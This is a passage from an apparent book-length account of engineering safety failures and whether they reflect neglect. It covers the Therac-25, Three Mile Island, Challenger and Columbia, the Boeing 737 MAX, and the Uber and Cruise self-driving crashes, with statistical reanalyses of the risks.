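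As its first remedy for the Therac-25, AECL wrote to hospitals on 15 April and told them to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape over the contacts. The FDA declared the machine defective on 2 May and told AECL to write to its customers again, because the first letter had not explained the defect or the danger.

### The counter that returned to zero

The sixth overdose happened in Yakima on 17 January 1987. The operator turned the turntable to the mirror position to line up the patient. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back, and started the beam. The patient felt burning in his chest. He received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and died in April from complications of the overdose, though he already had terminal cancer.

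AECL again suspected the hardware first. After a week of checks, it examined the software and found a second fault. While the operator prepared a treatment, the program repeated a set-up routine several hundred times. Each time, it added one to a number stored in a single byte of memory. The program checked the turntable only if that number was not zero.

One byte can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so when the program added one to 255, the number went back to 0. The program therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator had given the "set" command at exactly that moment, and the machine fired the full beam with the mirror still in place. To fix the fault, AECL changed the program to store a fixed non-zero number on each pass instead of counting.

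The FDA no longer trusted repairs of this kind. One of its directors wrote in February that, given the machine's history, he was not convinced that the software had no other dangerous faults. On 10 February the agency told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment, and Canada did the same. The recommendation lasted until August. The final repair plan included the independent turntable monitor that the Hamilton consultant had proposed almost two years earlier, and a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the software did.

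### Was it neglect?

AECL did not need to predict either bug to guard against the danger. It knew that a strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position would be dangerous, and interlocks protect against that whatever causes it. It would be unfair to expect AECL to have found both bugs before selling the machine. Ed Miller, an FDA official, thought testing was unlikely to catch every error that depended on an operator acting within a tiny window of time.

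The remedy was almost certainly affordable too. Leveson and Turner give no price for the interlocks, but the Therac-20 had them, and a Vancouver clinic had added an extra one to its own Therac-25, though AECL called the addition redundant.

It is much less clear why AECL left so much to software. Leveson and Turner blame overconfidence and note that companies increasingly thought hardware backups were not worth the expense, but they have no document showing that AECL cut safety to save money or meet a deadline. Leveson adds in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. The case is therefore weak evidence that production pressure causes neglect, even though it is strong evidence of neglect.

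Different safeguards would have prevented different injuries. A turntable monitor connected to an interlock would probably have stopped the last Yakima overdose, but might not have stopped those at Tyler, where the turntable had moved to the electron position as the operator intended but the beam was wrong. The Therac-20's circuits blocked the Tyler fault, as Borger's fuses showed. Nobody established which faults caused the first three overdoses, so it is harder to say what would have prevented them. The clearest neglect came after Hamilton, when AECL turned down specific requests for protection and assured hospitals that the machine was safe without knowing what had gone wrong.

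Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on a single bug, since "there will always be another bug". If a software error were the whole explanation, the only solutions would be perfect software or no software. They also blame AECL for having no procedure to follow up reports of injuries. Still's first phone call should have started a full investigation, which might have spared the five later patients.

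Until 1990, only manufacturers and importers had to report injuries from medical devices. One government study found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report them too. The FDA also extended its procedures and guidelines to cover software. It had originally let AECL sell the Therac-25 after the company notified it that the machine was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. That comparison could easily fail to reveal the danger of removing the interlocks.

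Leveson and Turner cautioned that a company may stop looking for hazards once it has met an official standard. They gave much of the credit for fixing the Therac-25 to its users, who shared information and pressed AECL for changes. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where machines still had hardware backups, software often controlled those backups.

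## The Challenger accident and theories of organisational failure, 1979–2003

Leveson and Turner warned that software will always contain another bug. The sociologist Charles Perrow had already argued more broadly that some technologies will have accidents however careful their operators are. His main example was a nuclear accident in Pennsylvania. If Perrow is right, a disaster in such a technology is weak evidence of neglect.

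### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves for those pumps closed after maintenance. The reactor shut down automatically, though its fuel kept producing heat. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened, then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received an electrical signal to open. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed.

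Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Another gauge seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. About half the reactor's core melted. Little radiation got out, and most studies of people living nearby have found no clear effect on their health.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see, while tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, with little chance for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely disrupts the others. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the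 design, even if they are rare.

Perrow doubted that better management could solve the problem. Operators of a complex system need freedom to work out what is happening, while a tightly coupled system needs strict central control, and an organisation can't fully provide both. Extra safety devices add parts that can interact in new ways. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

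But Three Mile Island is also a case of neglect. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had also cut back the cooling water. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned that doing so could uncover the core. The company never sent its customers a clear instruction, which would have cost almost nothing and might well have saved the reactor. Even in a system that will eventually have accidents, a particular accident may have been cheap to prevent.

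### Damage that became acceptable

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters.

The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each booster in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup. When the fuel ignited, pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap between the metal parts. The designers expected a layer of putty to keep all hot gas away from the rings.

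In a 1977 test, the metal parts of the joint bent apart instead of together. This widened the gap and could leave the backup ring unable to seal it. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. Thiokol doubted that the bending would cause serious trouble, and NASA kept the design. In 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup might not work, so a failure of the first ring alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules did not allow this, but officials signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch.

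On the second flight, in November 1981, gas had already burned 0.053 inches into one of the rings. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away 0.090 inches at most. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA accepted further burning because of that 5 percent margin. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned away 0.171 inches of a ring in a nozzle joint and damaged the backup ring behind it.

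Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, responded by imposing a "launch constraint", which he then waived for six flights in a row. He told the Presidential Commission that a constraint meant reviewing the problem before each launch. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, understood it to mean that a launch could not proceed until everyone agreed the problem was under control.

One safety check made the damage more likely. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they leaked. Higher pressure made the test more reliable, but it also blew holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage at those joints rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent. Both NASA and Thiokol knew that the test could cause damage.

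Cold was a further danger. After the coldest launch so far, at 53°F in January 1985, engineers found jet-black soot behind the first ring. Thiokol then tested how well a squeezed ring sprang back as the metal moved away from it. The ring stayed in contact at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had still not recovered when the testers stopped the test after ten minutes. In July Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president that a failed joint could kill a crew. Thiokol set up a task force, but in October one of its managers wrote "HELP!" at the start of a report on the group's progress.

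### The teleconference of 27 January

The forecast for *Challenger*'s launch was about 26°F. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that they opposed launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flight experience. Robert Lund, the vice president whom Boisjoly had warned, presented the recommendation.

George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said a 53°F limit might mean waiting until April. Boisjoly could not put numbers on his concern when asked. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

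Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of it. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended launching.

Lund later told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." This reversal matters most when evidence is scarce. Missing data stops a launch if engineers must show that it is safe, just as missing data had kept thalidomide off the market in the United States, but the launch can go ahead without that data if they must show that it is unsafe.

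No engineer could have proved that the seals would fail. Five of them held, as the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly at a hearing, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

Later that night Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, but only about the weather in the area where ships were to recover the boosters. He regarded the O-ring question as settled at his own level. The Commission judged it highly unlikely that NASA's senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

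### What 24 safe flights could prove

Mulloy's 24 flights had all come home safely, but they proved little. Let *p* be the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight, and suppose it stays the same each time. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)<sup>24</sup>. At 95 percent confidence, the record rules out only values of *p* that would make such a run less than 5 percent likely. The limit is where

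(1 − *p*)<sup>24</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/24</sup> ≈ 0.117.

The record was therefore compatible with a loss rate as high as about 12 percent, or one shuttle in every eight or nine flights.

Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that NASA's management put the risk of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. To support the managers' figure at 95 percent confidence, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, which would take more than 800 years at one launch a day. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the shuttle's record before Challenger gave little evidence of which estimate was correct.

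The record of other rockets was better evidence. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, which was a good reason to want a lower failure rate but not evidence that NASA had achieved one. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, and by the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, two of its 135 flights had ended in the loss of the vehicle.

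Some people at NASA distrusted such calculations altogether. Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) that "statistics don't count for anything."

Counting flights only as safe or lost also ignores the burned rings. Officials had found the burns reassuring because they were only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. Engineers designed the beam not to crack at all, so the bridge has no safety factor. Nobody fully understood why the rings burned more on some flights than others, so nobody could be confident that the next burn would be no deeper.

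### The flights that people left out

The flight record contained better evidence about cold than anyone used that night. Seven earlier flights had come back with damaged O-rings in the joints between booster segments, the same type of joint that failed on *Challenger*. The joint temperatures on those flights were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. It is hard to see a pattern in these seven temperatures alone.

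The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley examined this mistake in a 1989 article, whose introduction Cherry, in *Challenger*, reprints. They explain that people omitted the undamaged flights because they thought those flights contained no information about temperature. Including them changes the picture:

| Joint temperature | Flights examined | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
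| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

The boosters from one other flight sank, so nobody could examine them. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or about 1 in 250.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression, which fits a curve to the probability of an event. Simonoff (1999), in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, fits such a curve to the same 23 flights, each with six main O-rings in these joints. If *q* is the chance that a given ring suffers damage at a temperature of *T* degrees Fahrenheit, then

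ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*T*.

At 70°F this gives each ring a 5 percent chance of damage. At 31°F, the temperature of the joints at launch, the right-hand side is about 1.5, which means an 82 percent chance.

Most damaged O-rings had still sealed their joints. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated the probability of a catastrophic joint failure as at least 13 percent at 31°F and at least 2 percent at 60°F.

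These figures are rough. No shuttle had flown below 53°F, and Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call going from there to 31°F an enormous extrapolation. The figures also depend heavily on one unusual flight, at 75°F, which Thiokol's critics had cited. When Simonoff leaves it out, the estimate for 31°F rises from 82 to 96 percent. Still, NASA did not need a precise estimate to see that a warmer day would be safer.

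*Representation and Misrepresentation* examines the design writer Edward Tufte's argument that Thiokol's engineers had the necessary data but displayed it badly. A good graph would probably have helped, but the engineers' physical evidence, the black soot and the rubber that did not spring back, also failed to persuade the managers. Boisjoly had been trying to get more data on the rubber since October.

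### Did the managers gamble with lives?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and believed the joint was an acceptable risk. When she began her research, she had expected to find, roughly, that they knew the launch might kill the crew and went ahead to keep to the schedule.

Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance, an idea that Barkett and colleagues later applied to AI developers. Engineers found unexpected damage and treated it as a possible danger. They studied it, found a reason to think the joint would still work, and officially accepted the risk. When the next flight returned safely, they came to see the damage as normal, and the next review started from that assumption. In Vaughan's account, production pressure mattered mainly because it had shaped what people at NASA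 regarded as normal.

Some of the testimony supports her. NASA had called off a launch on the morning of 27 January because of crosswinds, and managers determined to launch whatever the risk would not have done so. Boisjoly also accepted that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's advice and decide against it.

Perrow thought Vaughan gave culture too much weight and power too little. Marshall was Thiokol's customer, and Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor. Lund reversed his position after Marshall's managers criticised it and his own superior told him to think like a manager. Vaughan's theory explains the years of growing tolerance well, but it is less convincing about that half-hour, when managers overruled engineers who had not accepted the risk.

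The launch was neglectful on either account. Thiokol and Marshall knew of the hazard, and waiting for warmer weather would probably have saved the crew at little cost. Fixing the joint was much more expensive. NASA redesigned it after the accident and did not fly the shuttle again for 32 months. The accounts differ mainly on whether new managers would have behaved differently.

### Organisations with few accidents

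Aircraft carriers have far fewer accidents than they would if Perrow were completely right. Crews launch and land jets within seconds of each other on a crowded deck, beside fuel and bombs, and many of the sailors are barely out of school. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant to find out how they kept accidents rare.

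They called these high-reliability organisations. The leaders put safety first, the staff trained constantly, and people checked one another's work. Authority also shifted with the situation. A carrier normally has a strict hierarchy, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger on deck can stop a landing. In one often-told case, a sailor on the *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The ship sent its aircraft to land ashore until the crew found the tool, and the next day his commanders praised him in front of the crew.

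This suggests an answer to Perrow's dilemma, since an organisation can be centralised in routine work but let the person nearest the danger decide in an emergency. However, the researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not show that these habits caused the records. Careless organisations might have some of the same habits. Navies also have large budgets and can keep crews training for months, which few companies could afford.

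The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying the American military's control of its nuclear weapons. There had never been an accidental nuclear war, so this case seemed likely to support the high-reliability researchers, but Sagan searched the archives and found many near misses.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off an alarm. The intruder was apparently a bear. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

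Sagan also found safety measures that created dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar. In 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear weapons aboard. If it had hit the radar station, commanders might have mistaken the accident for the start of a war.

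Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better, and added that organisations often fail to learn from near misses because the people involved want to avoid blame. His evidence is not conclusive, because a defender of the high-reliability view can reply that somebody stopped the planes at Volk Field. But his findings show that an organisation with a clean safety record may still have had many near misses, as the shuttle programme had before 1986.

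### *Columbia*

After *Challenger*, Boisjoly wrote in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that the two organisations had not adequately rethought risk. NASA did make some effort, inviting the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell in 1988 to study parts of the shuttle. She chose the tiles that protected it from heat on re-entry, as she recounts in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*. Her 1990 study with Paul Fischbeck identified insulation falling from the shuttle's fuel tank as a hazard to the tiles.

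On 16 January 2003, a piece of this insulating foam broke off during *Columbia*'s launch and hit its left wing. It damaged a carbon panel on the wing's front edge, not the tiles Paté-Cornell had studied. When *Columbia* re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing and the shuttle broke apart. All seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which Vaughan assisted, found that NASA's original design rules did not allow any foam to hit the shuttle. Yet foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of *Atlantis*'s boosters, and NASA kept flying while it studied the cause.

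While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing, and managers turned down or cancelled the requests. The managers wanted evidence that the pictures were necessary, which the engineers could not get without the pictures. The Board observed that the engineers again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. The engineers also relied on a computer model that Boeing had calibrated with pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam.

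Pictures of the damage might have saved the crew. At the Board's request, NASA studied the possibility of a rescue and found that if it had recognised the damage early in the flight, it might have been able to launch *Atlantis* before *Columbia*'s supplies ran out. The rescue would have been risky, partly because *Atlantis* could have lost foam too.

The Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the *Challenger* accident. Managers were again under schedule pressure, this time to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004. NASA had set up an independent safety office at its headquarters, as the Presidential Commission recommended in 1986, but many of the shuttle's safety staff still got their funding from the programme they were supposed to check.

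## The Boeing 737 MAX and self-driving cars, 2011–2024

The schedule pressure on NASA came largely from its own promises, but Boeing was also trying to catch up with a rival. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with engines that burned much less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but in 2011 it decided to put new engines on the 737, which had first entered service in the 1960s, and called this version the 737 MAX.

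Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing everyone on board. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157. The fullest account of how Boeing developed the aircraft is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so its judgments are those of one party, but it draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

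### Software that pushed the nose down

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward. When the nose was already high, they produced extra lift that made it rise too easily. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

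The aircraft had two sensors, one on each side, that measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. Pilots could counter this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still wrong five seconds later, MCAS pushed again. It pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

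Checking a second sensor would have made a false activation of MCAS far less likely. Suppose each sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours. With MCAS relying on one sensor, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have about 30 false activations a year. If MCAS acted only when both sensors indicated the same danger, and the sensors failed independently, the fleet would have less than one every 3,000 years. Failures are not fully independent in practice, since ice or birds can damage both sensors, but in each crash only the left one was wrong.

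MCAS also became more powerful during development. Boeing first intended it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It could then move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees, and only when readings from two kinds of sensor, one of them measuring acceleration, agreed. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees and dropped the acceleration requirement. Two such movements could take the stabiliser close to its limit. According to the committee, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

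Boeing was counting on pilots to respond quickly to a fault of this kind, and federal guidance assumed that they would react within four seconds. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that it told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines or pilots.

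Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight manual. The FAA agreed without knowing about the more powerful version. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS misfired on the same aircraft, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely but did not record this step in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn of it.

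### The cost of a simulator

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator. This was a selling point, because airlines would save money and would not have to take pilots off the schedule. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on this contract alone.

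The minutes of a 2013 meeting show that Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They warned that if they called it new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact." Managers also turned down an engineer's proposal for a backup airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. In 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training, which it estimated would take about two hours.

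This evidence better explains why Boeing played down MCAS than why it used one sensor. No document the committee cites in its main findings shows a manager choosing a single sensor to save money. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told investigators that when he approved the 2016 redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had failed to counter it. Others at Boeing did know. One employee asked in 2015 whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and another raised similar concerns after a test flight in June 2016.

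The aircraft already had a second sensor, so the fix was mostly in software. Boeing eventually changed MCAS to compare the two sensors, turn off if they disagreed, and activate only once each time the nose rose too high. These changes would very probably have prevented both crashes. The pilots and airlines also made mistakes. Indonesia's investigators criticised Lion Air's maintenance, and American investigators complained that Ethiopia's final report covered too little of how the crew had handled the emergency. But those mistakes would hardly have mattered if MCAS had not kept pushing the nose down.

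In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the MAX's grounding would cost about $18.6 billion in compensation for airlines and higher production costs. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a federal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA. Much of that money also went to airlines. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots.

These costs complicate the simple theory that firms neglect safety because others bear the harm. If omitting the remedy saved Boeing $400 million and risked a loss of $18.6 billion, omitting it made financial sense only if the chance of that loss was below about 2 percent. Boeing therefore had a strong financial reason to look harder at MCAS. The most likely explanation for why it did not is that its managers thought the danger was remote. The managers' incentives also differed from the company's. Boeing rewarded Teal with stock for keeping the programme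 on schedule. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits.

### Inspectors on the company's payroll

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees certify parts on its behalf. At Boeing these employees were called authorised representatives. They knew the aircraft better than most outsiders, and the FAA had relied on such arrangements for decades while flying became much safer.

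But an authorised representative who finds a problem may have to delay a project run by his own employer. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. At least four representatives knew about the test pilot's ten-second reaction, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The committee acknowledged that failing to report such information did not always break the rules.

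In another case, Boeing did break the rules. Every MAX was supposed to have an alert that told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that a software error had disabled the alert on more than 80 percent of the fleet. It decided not to fix the error until 2020, and an authorised representative agreed. Boeing kept delivering aircraft without telling airlines about the fault, including Lion Air, whose manual described the alert as if it worked.

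The FAA also made mistakes. In December 2018, after the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix to MCAS the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. At the Department of Transportation's current value of more than $13 million a life, those deaths would be a loss of about $38 billion. The FAA let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on the software, and said it lacked the data to justify a grounding. Like NASA, it treated missing data as a reason to keep flying. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

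Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate. In November 2020 the FAA let the MAX return to service, this time with simulator training. The next month Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the employees who certify aircraft on its behalf.

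### Uber in Tempe

Uber also started behind. Google had begun working on self-driving cars in 2009, in the project that became Waymo, while Uber set up its self-driving division only in 2015. In March 2018 the New York Times reported that Uber was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between interventions by its human operators in Arizona. Waymo had reported an average of about 5,600 miles in California. Companies counted interventions differently, but Waymo's figure was more than 400 times Uber's target.

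On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets them out in detail:

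| Seconds before impact | What the car's system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, soon predicted to continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classified her as unknown and planned to steer around her |
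| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time Uber's system changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but without them the system repeatedly assumed that she was standing still or moving along the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

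The system first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away. At 44 miles per hour, a car braking at the system's limit needs about 90 feet to stop once the brakes are fully on. The system therefore lost most of the available time by failing to predict her path.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared false alarms. A car that brakes hard for an imaginary obstacle may cause the driver behind to crash into it. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but did not warn her. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow down gradually, even though a slower impact is less likely to kill a person. By simple arithmetic, full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact could have cut the impact speed from 39 to roughly 18 miles per hour. That is a best case, because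 Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up.

The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber's self-driving system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with that system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. Uber had turned the system off because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. It had solved both problems with Volvo's help by the time it resumed testing nine months after the crash.

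The remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. It found that Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because of drugs, also contributed.

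However, people watching a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, and Uber knew that its operators did too. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its rules on phone use. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely checked the recordings. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, was still using two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

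Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. Uber could have afforded to do more for safety. If an extra operator had cost $60,000 a year, doubling the staff of 254 operators in Tempe would have added about $15 million a year, compared with the $457 million Uber spent on self-driving cars and similar projects in 2018.

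Uber's crash involved neglect by the standard used for the dosing app, because the hazard was known, several remedies were affordable and any one of them might have saved Herzberg. Uber had mixed reasons for leaving them out. It cut the second operator partly to test more cars, but it delayed braking to try to prevent a different kind of accident.

In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had given up its self-driving division in December 2020, handing it to a competitor, Aurora, along with a $400 million investment. The crash, which had stopped Uber's road tests for nine months, was only part of the reason, as the company was also losing a great deal of money in the pandemic.

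### What Cruise left out

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman there and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but struck her and stopped on top of her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull out of traffic, as it was programmed to do after minor crashes, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

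Pulling over is usually safer, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. But Cruise had not given the car a reliable way to tell whether someone was underneath it. In a technical review commissioned by Cruise, the engineering firm Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised a collision had happened and would not have driven on without investigating.

By the next morning, many people at Cruise knew about the dragging, but the company left it out of its public statements. Cruise's staff showed officials a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, apparently expecting the video to make it obvious. A bad internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only the part up to the first stop, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

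Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had intended to deceive them. In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted filing a false report that omitted the dragging, in order to influence a federal investigation.

Losing the regulators' trust hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on the business. It cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. The crash and the concealment had made both problems worse, but Cruise was already losing huge sums before the crash and might have failed anyway.

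Unlike adding a second sensor or a second operator, telling regulators about the dragging would have cost nothing at the time. It could not have helped the woman, who was already injured, but regulators need such reports to prevent further accidents. Without one, they could not have judged whether other Cruise cars might do the same thing.

### What Waymo's record can prove

Waymo expanded more slowly than Cruise and has a much better safety record. In a 2025 article in Traffic Injury Prevention, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse (95 percent confidence interval, 39 to 99 percent) and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, differences much too large to be due to chance.

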